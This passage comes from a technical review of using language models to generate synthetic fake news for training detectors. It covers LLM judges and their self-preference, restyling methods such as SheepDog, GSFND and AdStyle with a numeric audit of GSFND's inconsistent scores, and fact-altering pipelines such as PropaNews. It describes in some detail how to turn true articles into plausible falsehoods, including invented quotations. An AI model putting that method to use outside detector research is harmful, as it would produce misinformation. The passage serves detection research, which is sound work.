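| Perplexity | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.57 |

The generated headlines score about the same as the real ones on the two similarity measures, if anything slightly higher. But they almost never name a person, place or organisation. Babalola and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 avoids putting names into negative news. They call the lack of names the only marked difference, though the generated headlines also have a reading level three grades higher. Their prompt may have contributed to the higher reading level, since it asked for content words without short function words such as "the".

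The perplexity calculation is probably wrong. A value of 1.16 means that a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, gave the correct next word a typical probability of about 0.86. Real headlines are far less predictable than that.

If someone added headlines like those of Babalola and colleagues to just one class of a detector's training set, the missing names would give the detector a shortcut. Average similarity did not reveal the missing names, but a simple count of word types did. Babalola and colleagues did not train a detector themselves, and their headlines carry no fake-news or clickbait labels.

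### Language models as judges

Builders also ask a language model to judge the generated texts. The prompt contains the text, a question such as whether the rewrite keeps the seed's claim, and a scale for the answer. For example, Sittar and colleagues had a model score their synthetic fakes for coherence, dissimilarity and correctness.

Model judges agree only moderately with people. In *Towards Synthesizing Normative Data for Cognitive Assessments* (2025), a model's scores for synthetic speech responses correlated at 0.448 and 0.392 with those of two human annotators, about as well as the human scores correlated with each other. The model's scores were higher on average.

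Models also tend to prefer their own output. This bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same answer gets from other models. In this test on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the names were shown.

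The size and direction of the bias depend on the judge. *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models score their own writing too low. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites evidence that the models best at recognising their own writing favour it most. The obvious precaution for detector builders is to use a judge from a different model family than the generator. A model that judges its own articles may also repeat its mistakes, for instance by accepting a false claim that it treated as true when it wrote the article.

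### Whether the scores predict a better detector

Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) give the main early overview in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*. They define quality as how correct the examples are and how well they fit the target task, diversity as how much of the possible range they cover, and complexity as how difficult they are. They conclude that quality mostly helps a model on test data that resembles its training data, while diversity mostly helps on data that differs from it. Complexity helps with both until the examples become too hard. If this carries over to detectors, diversity should matter a lot, because fake news will change over time.

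Quality and diversity can conflict. In one case from the survey, researchers used ChatGPT's ratings to cut a set of 52,000 training instructions to the 9,000 rated highest. The resulting model gave better answers overall but did worse at coding. The survey also cites cases where more diverse data was associated with worse results. Most of its evidence comes from chatbots, mathematics and images. The survey describes perplexity as both a measure of quality, where low is good, and a measure of complexity, where high means harder.

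*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest later evidence in favour of diversity. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite school maths problems into seven datasets of nearly equal size, using between 0.1% and 10% of the original training problems as seeds, and trained a small Llama model on each dataset. Their diversity score correlated at 0.973 with accuracy on the original test problems, while closeness to the reference data had no significant correlation with accuracy. However, the number of seeds determined how diverse each dataset was, so any score that rises with the number of seeds would have correlated with accuracy about as well.

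Results for text classifiers are more mixed. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) tested several ways to get more varied paraphrases from a language model. Forbidding certain words raised lexical diversity slightly but had no consistent effect on classifiers trained on the paraphrases. Giving the model hints improved the classifiers without consistently raising lexical diversity. In fake-news detection, AdStyle, a method that rewrites known fakes in new styles, produced a better detector from a less lexically varied training set.

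*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) tested the measures most directly, though on patents. Six open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters generated examples for classifiers that sort patents into 64 technical categories. With only 165 real patents to start from, generated sets that were farther from the real patents gave larger improvements, with a correlation of 0.95 between distance and improvement. This was because paraphrasing, which stayed close to the real patents, produced only about 400 examples, while writing new texts produced over 22,000. With 1,409 real patents, closer sets did better (a correlation of −0.73), and with all 9,566 the correlation was nearly zero.

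Yousefiramandi and Cooney also had a language model judge 16,000 of the generated texts. Its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the classifiers' F1. The correlation was lower for technical plausibility, at 0.13, and highest for how well the text fitted its label, at 0.58. This supports checking labels before writing quality, though label fit still accounts for only about a third of the variation in F1. MAUVE was below 0.03 for every set, so it couldn't separate good sets from bad.

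Text that both people and models rate as better isn't always more useful to the system that uses it. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), four model judges and six human experts ranked four versions of a text collection in the same order, but the better-rated versions didn't make a search system more accurate.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney recommend testing the trained classifier on held-out data. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trains BERT only on generated texts and tests it on real ones, with five runs per dataset to average out chance. The reverse test, training on real texts and testing on generated ones, can mislead. *EPSVec* (2026) found that texts from several generators were much easier to classify than real ones, probably because the texts made their labels too obvious. *A Reinforcement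 Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) warns that such high scores can also occur because the generated data lacks outliers or nearly copies the training data. To find out whether generated examples help a fake-news detector, a builder has to train it with and without them and compare the two versions on the same human-written news.

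## Experiments that rewrite known fake news in new styles

The easiest way to get new examples of fake news is to rewrite articles already found to be fake. Researchers take an article labelled fake, have a language model rewrite it in another style, such as that of a news agency or a tabloid, and give the rewrite the same label. They again test the method by comparing detectors trained with and without the rewrites. The rewrites need no fact-checking if the original label is correct and the model changes only the style.

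Some researchers restyle known fake news to add examples to a training set that has too few fakes. Others do it to prepare detectors for people who use a language model to make false stories sound respectable. This second group also restyles the real articles, so that sober and lurid writing appear under both labels and tone no longer predicts the label. Machine-written text then appears under both labels too. If only the fakes were restyled, a detector could learn to identify machine-written text instead of fake news.

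### SheepDog's four tones

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) began *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* by testing how much ordinary detectors rely on tone. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the fake articles in their test sets in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They had trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the original articles, and it did worse on the rewritten ones in all three datasets. On LUN (Labeled Unreliable News), where the fakes are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, it did little better than guessing.

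Their remedy, SheepDog, changes how a RoBERTa detector is trained. For every training article, real or fake, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a sober tone ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and one in a lurid tone ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). Training then minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the usual loss on the original article. The second, the style alignment loss, is the average difference between the detector's prediction for the original and its predictions for the two rewrites. This loss is large if, for example, the detector gives an article a 0.9 probability of being fake but gives its sober version only 0.4. The third is for a side task, predicting which faults GPT-3.5 found in each fake article, such as a lack of credible sources.

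The table gives macro-F1 scores. "Restyled" refers to the CNN and *National Enquirer* rewrites.

| Detector | Test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | original | 0.874 | 0.741 | 0.821 |
| RoBERTa | restyled | 0.762 | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| SheepDog | original | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.930 |
| SheepDog | restyled | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.856 |
| SheepDog without rewrites | restyled | 0.767 | 0.710 | 0.533 |

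Without the rewrites, SheepDog does about as well as RoBERTa on restyled news, so nearly all of its improvement comes from them. But the PolitiFact test set has only about 90 articles, so SheepDog's lead there, averaged over ten runs, is four or five articles.

GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the restyled test articles, so SheepDog might have gained simply from training on GPT-3.5's prose. Wu and colleagues also trained a version on rewrites by Llama 2. It scored 0.808, 0.740 and 0.819 on the three restyled sets, so using the same generator for training and testing explains little of the gain, except perhaps a few points on LUN.

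On the original, human-written articles, SheepDog beats RoBERTa by a small margin on PolitiFact and GossipCop but by 11 points on LUN. Wu and colleagues attribute the LUN result to the training and test articles coming from different websites, which means that learning the house styles of the training sites doesn't help a detector on the test. If so, the result would be a good argument for restyling, but they also describe their LUN split as random, which would normally put articles from the same sites in both the training and test sets.

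To check that the rewrites kept their original labels, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim of one text in each pair and decide whether the other text supported it. Between 86% and 89% of the pairs passed, depending on the dataset and the direction of the comparison. The check covered only the sober rewrites, which GPT-3.5 had also written. A rewrite could also pass while weakening the central claim. In the paper's printed example, a gossip article about a former president's daughter, the sober version adds "allegedly" to an accusation that the original states as fact. Later research has focused on emotional rewriting, as in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026).

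### How GSFND adds fakes

Tong and colleagues restyle only fake articles, because they want to make up for a shortage of them. They call their system GSFND, for "generate first and then sample". The generator is ChatGLM-6B, an open Chinese and English model with about 6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. For each fake article in the training set, it lists the key points, then writes a new version that should keep the meaning. It does this three times, once to paraphrase the article ("rewrite"), once to add material ("expand") and once to imitate an official news report ("disguise").

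GossipCop's 1,006 training fakes therefore become 4,024, and Weibo21's 2,873 become 11,492. Used in full, these fakes would outnumber the real articles, of which GossipCop has 2,878 and Weibo21 has 2,331. Tong and colleagues use a reinforcement learning agent, a program that tries different actions and learns from the resulting rewards, to choose how many fakes to include.

At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*. It contains:

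- the ratio of real to fake articles in the current training set
- the same ratio within each of eight topics, such as politics, crime and sport
- the probabilities of "real" and "fake" that a previously trained model gives each article
- the topic of each article

The agent then chooses one of four *actions*, which set the amount of fake news at 50%, 100%, 150% or 200%. The percentages appear to be relative to the number of real articles, because Tong and colleagues report the best settings as real-to-fake ratios of 1:0.5 for GossipCop and 1:1.5 for Weibo21. After a round of training on the new mixture, the agent receives a *reward* based on the detector's scores on the validation set:

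reward = α × accuracy + β × macro-F1

Tong and colleagues chose weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for macro-F1. A detector with an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro-F1 of 0.80 would score 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.84.

The agent learns by Q-learning. A small neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, training moves the estimate towards a target:

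target = reward + λ × (highest Q available in the next state)

The factor λ sets how much future rewards count. Q-learning is useful when an action affects the reward only several steps later, as in a game. Here the agent chooses from only four amounts, so a builder could train one detector with each and keep the one that does best on the validation set. Tong and colleagues don't compare their agent with this simpler method, so it's unclear what the agent adds.

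The 1:0.5 ratio for GossipCop gives about 1,440 fakes, compared with the original 1,006. If the program draws them evenly from the pool, about 1,080 are machine-written and 360 human-written. The detector would then train on fewer human-written fakes in each round than an ordinary detector does.

### Checking GSFND's scores

GSFND's reported F1 on fakes is 0.883 on GossipCop and 0.884 on Weibo21. The best competing system, from *LLM-GAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024), scores 0.712 and 0.796. It prompts a language model to play both forger and detector. Tong and colleagues describe their gain on GossipCop as 24%, which is relative to the competitor's score, and the absolute gain is 17 points.

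The other scores they compare against, including BERT's, match to three decimal places those that Hu, Sheng and colleagues had published for the same data split in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*. Reusing published scores is legitimate if the test set is the same.

GSFND's own scores don't fit together. In a test with two classes, the two F1 scores determine the accuracy. Rearranging the earlier formula, F1 = 2c / (2c + e), gives each class's correct labels (c) per error in the whole test (e):

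c / e = F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

For every error it makes on GossipCop, BERT labels 0.80 fakes and 5.45 real articles correctly, a total of 6.25 correct labels. Its accuracy must then be 6.25 / 7.25 = 0.862, which is the published figure. The table applies the same check to GSFND and to the versions from which Tong and colleagues removed one component.

| Data | System | F1 real | F1 fake | Macro-F1 | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, implied |
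|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | BERT | 0.916 | 0.615 | 0.765 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| GossipCop | GSFND | 0.945 | 0.883 | 0.914 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| GossipCop | without generated news | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| GossipCop | without the agent | 0.801 | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| GossipCop | without topics | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.831 | 0.793 | 0.831 |
| Weibo21 | BERT | 0.769 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
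| Weibo21 | GSFND | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.899 | 0.880 |
| Weibo21 | without generated news | 0.653 | 0.615 | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.635 |
| Weibo21 | without the agent | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.780 |
| Weibo21 | without topics | 0.783 | 0.794 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

Of the eight GSFND rows, only the full system on GossipCop passes. In five of the six rows with a component removed, macro-F1 is higher than accuracy, which is impossible. With generated news removed, for example, macro-F1 on GossipCop is 0.725 and accuracy is 0.672. Averaging over several runs can't explain this, because macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy in any single run. A different definition of macro-F1 can't explain it either, because the published values are the plain averages of the two F1 scores.

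The full system's Weibo21 results are even less consistent with the stated test set of 814 fake and 1,137 real posts. F1 is higher for fake posts than for real ones, so the detector must have labelled more fake posts than real posts correctly. Since there are only 814 fake posts, it must have labelled fewer than 1,628 of the 1,951 posts correctly. Its accuracy would then be below 0.834, but Tong and colleagues report 0.899.

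The GossipCop row that passes doesn't fit its stated test set either. Its scores imply that the fakes the detector caught made up 28% of the test articles, and that all fakes, including any it missed, made up between 28% and 36%. But the stated test set has 234 fakes among 1,258 articles, which is 19%. Elsewhere in the paper, Tong and colleagues say they used a fixed ratio of real to fake articles in the test set, "e.g., 1:1", which would make 50% of the articles fake.

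F1 on fakes rises when fakes make up more of the test set. If a third of the test articles were fake, LLM-GAN would score about 0.77 instead of 0.712 while catching the same share of fakes and wrongly flagging the same share of real articles. GSFND would still be ahead, but by about 11 points instead of 17.

To test what the rewrites contribute, Tong and colleagues removed the generated news from GSFND. Macro-F1 on Weibo21 fell from 0.880 to 0.634, and they conclude that varied fakes are crucial. But plain BERT, which uses no generated news, scores 0.753, so the rest of GSFND seems to make BERT much worse. Part of the gain credited to the rewrites therefore seems to come from offsetting that harm. The full system beats plain BERT by 0.127, about half the 0.246 lost by removing the rewrites.

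One possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Tong and colleagues set it to 0.0001, five times the rate used for SheepDog. Another is that they may have kept BERT's weights fixed, since they describe BERT as a feature extractor.

On GossipCop, removing the generated fakes lowered F1 more on real articles (by 0.228) than on fakes (by 0.151). The version without generated news still had an F1 of 0.732 on fakes, higher than LLM-GAN's, but its F1 on real news was far below BERT's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rewrites mainly help a detector recognise fakes.

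The reason for adding fakes also doesn't apply to Weibo21, whose training set already has more fakes than real posts. BERT's F1 there is only three points lower on fakes than on real posts, compared with 30 points lower on GossipCop. The agent still raised the ratio of fakes to real posts from 1.23 to 1.5. Tong and colleagues suggest that more fakes are needed because Weibo's language is informal, but they don't test this.

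An appendix to the GSFND paper reports results with Llama 3 as the generator, and results on a third dataset, from Twitter. The Twitter row for ChatGLM-6B and the Weibo21 row for Llama 3 have the same macro-F1 (0.852), accuracy (0.843) and F1 on real news (0.832), which looks like a copying error. With so many inconsistencies, GSFND's scores can't be used to estimate how much rewriting helps. Researchers still cite the paper, for instance in the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026).

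### A true story labelled fake

Tong and colleagues print one GossipCop seed with its three rewrites. The seed, labelled fake, is an article about the actress Alicia Silverstone filing for divorce from the musician Christopher Jarecki. It names the court, gives the couple's ages as 41 and 47, and says they will share custody of their son.

The story's central claim is true. CBS News' *Alicia Silverstone Divorcing Husband Of Nearly 13 Years* (2018), an Associated Press report, confirms the filing, the court, the ages and the custody arrangement. Fox News' *Alicia Silverstone divorces husband Christopher Jarecki after 13 years* (2018) dates the filing to 25 May 2018. The seed does contain some ordinary reporting errors. It gives the son's age as both six and seven, and it says the couple separated in February, which is when they announced the separation. WFTV's *Alicia Silverstone files for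 divorce from husband of 20 years, Christopher Jarecki* reports that Silverstone gave March 2016 as the date of separation.

The wrong label probably comes from the web searches Shu and colleagues used to find the stories GossipCop had debunked. For example, they took a headline saying that Jennifer Aniston was *not* wearing Brad Pitt's engagement ring, removed the "not", and searched for the rest. If the false story has disappeared from the web, such a search can easily return a true article about the same people. This may have happened with the Silverstone article, though the paper doesn't give its source.

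ChatGLM-6B then kept the meaning, as the prompt asked. The paraphrase repeats that Silverstone has filed for divorce. The "disguised" version reports it in an official tone. The expanded version adds that the couple married in 2005 in a lakeside ceremony after eight years of dating, which WFTV's report confirms. The training set now has four true articles about one divorce, all labelled fake. Tong and colleagues write that keeping the meaning "ensures that the generated news is still fake news", but that is true only if the seed was fake. A check that compares each rewrite with its seed would pass all three and miss the wrong labels.

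The share of GossipCop's fakes with wrong labels is unknown. If it were 5%, about 50 of the 1,006 training fakes would be mislabelled, and adding three rewrites of each fake would bring the number of mislabelled texts to about 200. They would still be 5% of the fakes, but their share of all available training texts would rise from 1.3% to 2.9%. Testing might not reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same collection process. A detector that has learned to call ordinary celebrity news fake could even score higher on the test set as a result.

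A different problem appears in the Weibo21 example, where much of one rewrite is reasonable commentary that argues against the seed, yet the rewrite carries the same label. The seed is a post complaining that a brand of sunflower seeds costs ten times as much in China as in the United States, and that Americans, who earn ten times as much, therefore have a hundred times the purchasing power. The paraphrase and the disguised version repeat this. The expanded version, in GPT-4o's English translation, muddles the comparison and then discusses tariffs, transport costs and brand premiums. It suggests that Chinese buyers may be paying for better quality, and concludes that the issue can't be judged in absolute terms. Of the three kinds of rewrite, expansion gives the model the most room to add such commentary.

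### How AdStyle chooses its styles

SheepDog's researchers picked its four tones by hand. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, let a language model look for styles that the current detector handles badly. Their method, AdStyle, restyles real and fake articles alike, with GPT-3.5 as the generator. Training runs for ten rounds, each with the same steps:

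1. GPT-3.5 receives earlier restyling instructions, each with a score for how much it confused the detector, and proposes 30 new ones.
2. It applies each new instruction to 30 articles from the training set.
3. A selection rule picks three of the 30 instructions.
4. GPT-3.5 restyles the whole training set with those three, and the detector trains on the originals and the rewrites together.

The confusion score is the distance between the detector's AUC on the restyled articles and 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. A score of zero means that the detector can no longer tell real from fake. Park and colleagues look for an AUC close to 0.5 rather than the lowest possible AUC. With an AUC far below 0.5, the detector would be systematically getting the labels backwards, which they take as a sign that the rewriting has disrupted the content as well as the style.

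The selection rule favors instructions that confuse the detector, preserve meaning and differ from one another. GPT-3.5 judges what share of the rewrites mean the same as their originals. To measure variety, the program averages the BERT embeddings of the 30 articles before and after restyling and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a vector for the direction in which each instruction moves the text. The program then shortens the vectors of instructions that confuse the detector little or often change the meaning, and picks three vectors that lie far apart. The vectors of weak instructions all lie close to zero, and therefore close to each other, so the rule is unlikely to choose several of them.

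The resulting instructions are stranger than SheepDog's. They include sarcastic, chaotic and apocalyptic tones, and some combine horror with surrealism. A true report rewritten as absurd comedy is still labelled real, although few readers would take it for accurate news. This suits the goal of making tone useless as a clue, but such texts don't belong in a dataset meant to represent real journalism.

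### What AdStyle achieved

For the main test, Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the test articles in the style of each of four publishers: CNN, *The New York Times*, *The Sun* and the *National Enquirer*. The table shows the average AUC over the four versions of the PolitiFact test set, for detectors trained on different amounts of data.

| Detector | 10% of the data | 25% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
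| Plain | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.855 |
| SheepDog | 0.653 | 0.823 | 0.901 |
| AdStyle | 0.783 | 0.892 | 0.940 |

AdStyle's lead over SheepDog is largest with 10% of the data, or fewer than 80 training articles, which is encouraging for builders with few labelled examples. With all the data, the lead is 0.039 on PolitiFact but only 0.005 on GossipCop, where AdStyle scores 0.872 and SheepDog 0.867.

Park and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method and retrained the detector on PolitiFact. These are again averages over the four publishers' styles:

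| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full AdStyle | 0.940 |
| Selection ignores preserved meaning | 0.931 |
| Random selection | 0.930 |
| Selection ignores confusion | 0.927 |
| GPT-3.5 sees only "high", "medium" or "low" scores | 0.926 |
| Selection by confusion alone | 0.925 |
| GPT-3.5 sees no earlier instructions or scores | 0.883 |

Picking three of the 30 instructions at random works almost as well as using the selection rule, and clearly better than SheepDog. The test set has only about 155 articles, so an AUC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.02. Testing every version on the same articles removes some of that uncertainty, but differences of 0.01 are too small to rank the selection rules. The confusion scores are even noisier, with a standard error of about 0.1, because each is based on 30 articles. They are often too imprecise to separate more confusing instructions from less confusing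 ones.

The only large drop comes from hiding the earlier instructions and their scores. Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 learns from the scores what will confuse the detector. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 repeats itself, since the prompt asks for an instruction unlike all the earlier ones and GPT-3.5 can't tell which styles it has already proposed without the list. Replacing the exact scores with three rough levels causes only a small drop, which suggests that precise feedback isn't essential.

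The number of styles may matter more than how the program chooses them. AdStyle uses three instructions in each of ten rounds, so it can use up to 30 styles, while SheepDog uses four. Random selection also uses up to 30. Park and colleagues didn't test SheepDog with 30 fixed tones, which would have separated the benefit of having more styles from the benefit of searching for difficult ones.

GPT-3.5 wrote both AdStyle's training rewrites and the restyled test articles, so Park and colleagues repeated the test with articles restyled by Google's Gemini-Pro. AdStyle's AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.912, SheepDog's from 0.901 to 0.890 and the plain detector's from 0.855 to 0.831. The plain detector had never trained on GPT-3.5's writing, so its drop suggests that Gemini-Pro's versions were harder to classify. AdStyle's lead over the plain detector fell only from 0.085 to 0.081. This is good evidence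 that AdStyle doesn't depend on recognising one generator's prose, although both generators are now old.

AdStyle also did best against four other kinds of rewriting, including plain summaries and rewrites meant to evade detection. Its AUC on these ranged from 0.921 to 0.946, and SheepDog's from 0.900 to 0.930.

To explain the improvement, Park and colleagues compared AdStyle's rewrites with SheepDog's. AdStyle's had lower lexical diversity (0.503 against 0.634) but higher perplexity (9.05 against 4.26). The researchers argue that the detector benefits from sentence structures that were rare in its underlying language model's original training data. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in the number and kind of styles, and nonsensical text also has high perplexity. A better test would compare equally large sets of rewrites that differ only in perplexity.

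Park and colleagues plot a separate lexical diversity value for each text, so the measure seems to capture repeated words within a rewrite rather than similarity between rewrites. The lower lexical diversity therefore doesn't show that variety is unimportant. By their embedding measure, the instructions AdStyle chose were more varied than those chosen for confusion alone.

On PolitiFact's original, human-written articles, AdStyle had an AUC of 0.946, compared with 0.936 for the plain detector. UDA, an older method that in this test used articles machine-translated into German and back, reached 0.942. On the restyled articles, UDA scored 0.856, about the same as the plain detector. AdStyle's rewrites therefore helped a great deal with restyled news, but hardly more than back-translation did with the original articles.

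## Experiments that turn true articles into false ones

Researchers create new falsehoods by having a language model change what a trusted article reports, whereas restyling only produces more versions of fakes they already have. True articles are plentiful and include the day's news, so researchers can cover topics that no fact-checker has reached yet.

Altered true articles are harder to check than restyled fakes, though. A restyled fake repeats an existing false claim, which a fact-checker has usually assessed. When a model alters a true article, it introduces a new claim, so someone has to confirm that the claim is false and that the rest of the article doesn't contradict it.

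### One wrong figure in a council budget

Suppose a newspaper reports that the council of Eastmere, an invented town, has approved a £48 million budget, £3 million more than last year. The council will spend £6 million of it, an eighth of the total, on roads. Someone building a training dataset wants a version of the article with a false total.

The model first extracts the facts into a list. It then alters one of them, here by raising the total to £60 million. Last year's budget was £45 million, so two other facts have to change as well:

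| Fact | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | £48 million | £60 million |
| Rise since last year | £3 million | £15 million |
| Spending on roads | £6 million | £6 million |
| Roads' share of the total | one eighth | one tenth |

Next, the model regenerates the article from the new list, ideally leaving everything else alone. The last step is to check that the new total appears in the text and the old one is gone, even from the final paragraph. The figures must also agree, so the article can't call £6 million an eighth of £60 million. The new claim must also be false, which is easy to confirm here from the council's published budget.

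The case would be harder to judge if the model had added that councillors argued for three hours before the vote, because that could be true even though the original doesn't mention it. A change of wording may also leave a sentence true, as when "more than £40 million" replaces the figure.

Part of this check can be automated. A natural language inference model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither. A new sentence isn't false if the original entails it, and is probably false if the original contradicts it, provided the original was true. A person has to check the sentences that the original neither entails nor contradicts.

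### PropaNews

Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, built a dataset called PropaNews in this way before ChatGPT existed. They first read about 40 human-written articles that spread false claims. More than 55% of the articles mixed accurate and false information, typically with only one or two false claims. About a third used propaganda techniques. Earlier generators had invented most of an article, so Huang and McKeown decided to replace a single sentence.

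A summarisation program picks the most important sentence in a true article and deletes it. BART, a language model that can fill gaps in a text, then writes a replacement that fits the sentences on either side. BART sometimes just wrote a vaguer version of the deleted sentence, so the researchers trained it with a reward:

reward = −P(the deleted sentence entails the new one)

For each gap, BART writes one sentence by sampling from the likely words and another by always taking the most likely word. Each sentence's reward is the negative of its entailment probability. Training makes the sampled sentence's words more likely if its reward is higher than the other sentence's, and less likely if it is lower. For example, if the entailment probabilities are 0.1 for the sampled sentence and 0.6 for the other, the sampled sentence's reward is higher by 0.5. This training reduced the share of entailed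 replacements from 7.8% to 3.2%, and a filter removed the rest.

The reward penalises only entailment, so a new sentence can avoid the penalty even if it just adds an unrelated, true detail. Huang and McKeown therefore paid about 400 crowd workers to search trustworthy news sites for evidence, and kept only the sentences that the workers judged inaccurate. None of the later studies in this section describes such a thorough check for falsehood. But workers who found no evidence had to answer "inaccurate", so an obscure true detail could still be labelled false.

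BART also added propaganda to 60% of the fakes. Half of these got an invented quotation from an official or expert, and the other half got an emotive word, as when "clashes" became "deadly clashes". At first, every quotation used the same reporting phrase, which would have given detectors an easy shortcut, so the researchers varied the verbs and word order. The finished dataset has 2,256 articles, half of them fake.

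The researchers trained two detectors on PropaNews, RoBERTa and Grover, a model built to write and detect fake news. They tested both on human-written articles checked by two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact (517 real, 369 fake) and Snopes (430 real, 280 fake). The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. "Whole-article fakes" are articles that Grover wrote from scratch. Generating them is an older way to make training data.

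| Training data | RoBERTa, PolitiFact | RoBERTa, Snopes | Grover, PolitiFact | Grover, Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-article fakes | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.528 | 0.495 |
| PropaNews method, unchecked | 0.604 | 0.515 | 0.552 | 0.524 |
| PropaNews, checked | 0.653 | 0.530 | 0.604 | 0.541 |
| Checked, without propaganda | 0.618 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.509 |

The paper's abstract calls these F1 scores, but the results table labels the same numbers AUC. Human checking added about five points on PolitiFact and less than two on Snopes. Adding propaganda raised scores in all four columns, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Standard deviations between runs were as high as 7.6 points, so single comparisons are unreliable. The ranking of the first three rows is more convincing because it is the same in every column. Even the best detectors were only slightly better than guessing on Snopes.

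Huang and McKeown also enlarged the unchecked version of their training data to up to ten times its original size and tested RoBERTa on PolitiFact. Its performance improved until the data reached about five times the original amount, then levelled off. A clear gap remained between this detector and one trained on human-written articles from Snopes. Huang and McKeown suggest that the generated articles still differ from human fakes in style, in their narrow range of propaganda and in the kind of falsehood they contain.

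The plateau may also be due to a change in the seed articles. The original collection of true articles was too small for the larger experiments, so from five times upwards the researchers added articles from *The New York Times*, and the improvement stopped at that same point. The experiment used only unchecked examples. With checked ones, the improvement might have stopped later or at a higher point.

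More generated data of this kind can't fix some of the detector's mistakes. About 48% of the errors came from missing knowledge of recent events. RoBERTa correctly labelled 69.0% of fakes from before 2019 but only 51.9% of those from after 2019. RoBERTa's pretraining had ended before the pandemic, and PropaNews was built from older news.

### Editing a list of facts

In *Fact Manipulation in News* (2024), Golob and Sittar of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia followed nearly the same steps as in the Eastmere example, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They started from 426 articles on the Syrian war that an existing dataset labels as true. Llama extracted up to seven kinds of fact, such as the place of an attack and who carried it out. The researchers then produced 100 fake articles, each with three facts changed.

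Llama also checked whether each new fact matched the altered article. With this check, more than 90% of the new facts appeared in the text. But the old facts often remained too, especially in long articles. For example, Llama might move an attack to another town but leave the name of the neighbourhood unchanged. Some changes didn't make the article false. In one case, Llama changed unidentified casualties to civilians, which the article had already implied.

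The checker wasn't very accurate either. In an earlier trial with two changed facts per article, Llama used the lists of facts to tell true articles from their altered versions, with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.73. Some errors occurred because the article hadn't really changed, and others because Llama misjudged it. Golob and Sittar checked by hand and found that extracting and checking facts worked better than rewriting the article.

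Sittar and colleagues extended the method in 2025. They switched to COVID-19 vaccination because models had often refused to rewrite news about the war, though refusals remained a problem. From about 700 articles and 700 tweets, they got 338 altered articles and 481 altered tweets. Llama now listed every mention of a fact so that it could change them all consistently.

These alterations didn't always work. One seed article was a fact-check of a claim that cannabis kills the coronavirus. Llama was supposed to replace a warning about the drug's effects on young people with a claim that cannabis helps their development. The altered article contains both, along with the original's closing verdict of "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's rating for the most blatant falsehoods. It's hard to say what label it should have.

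Sittar and colleagues proposed three scores to detect problems like this:

- **Coherence** is the similarity between the BERT embeddings of neighbouring sentences.
- **Dissimilarity** measures whether the new facts differ in meaning from the old ones.
- **Correctness** measures whether the altered article contains the new facts.

The scores appear only as charts. The generated articles were more coherent than the originals, and most facts had changed in meaning. Correctness was the weakest of the three scores because Llama had trouble carrying out every step. A high coherence score doesn't rule out contradictions, since two sentences that contradict each other about cannabis would have similar embeddings. Repetition also raises the coherence score. None of the three scores directly measures whether a new claim is false, though a changed fact usually will be false if the original was true.

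To test the fakes as training data, the researchers added them to a sample of about 2,500 ordinary real and fake articles on COVID-19. They used two kinds of test, one that included generated fakes and one with only ordinary news. The table shows F1 for a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, on the first and for BERT on the second. The SVM used features designed to pick up factual inconsistencies.

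| Generated share of training data | SVM, test with generated fakes | BERT, ordinary news only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.529 | 0.778 |
| 10% | 0.561 | 0.789 |
| 20% | – | 0.734 |
| 30% | 0.585 | 0.432 |
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.432 |
| 70% | 0.650 | 0.616 |
| 90% | 0.695 | 0.432 |

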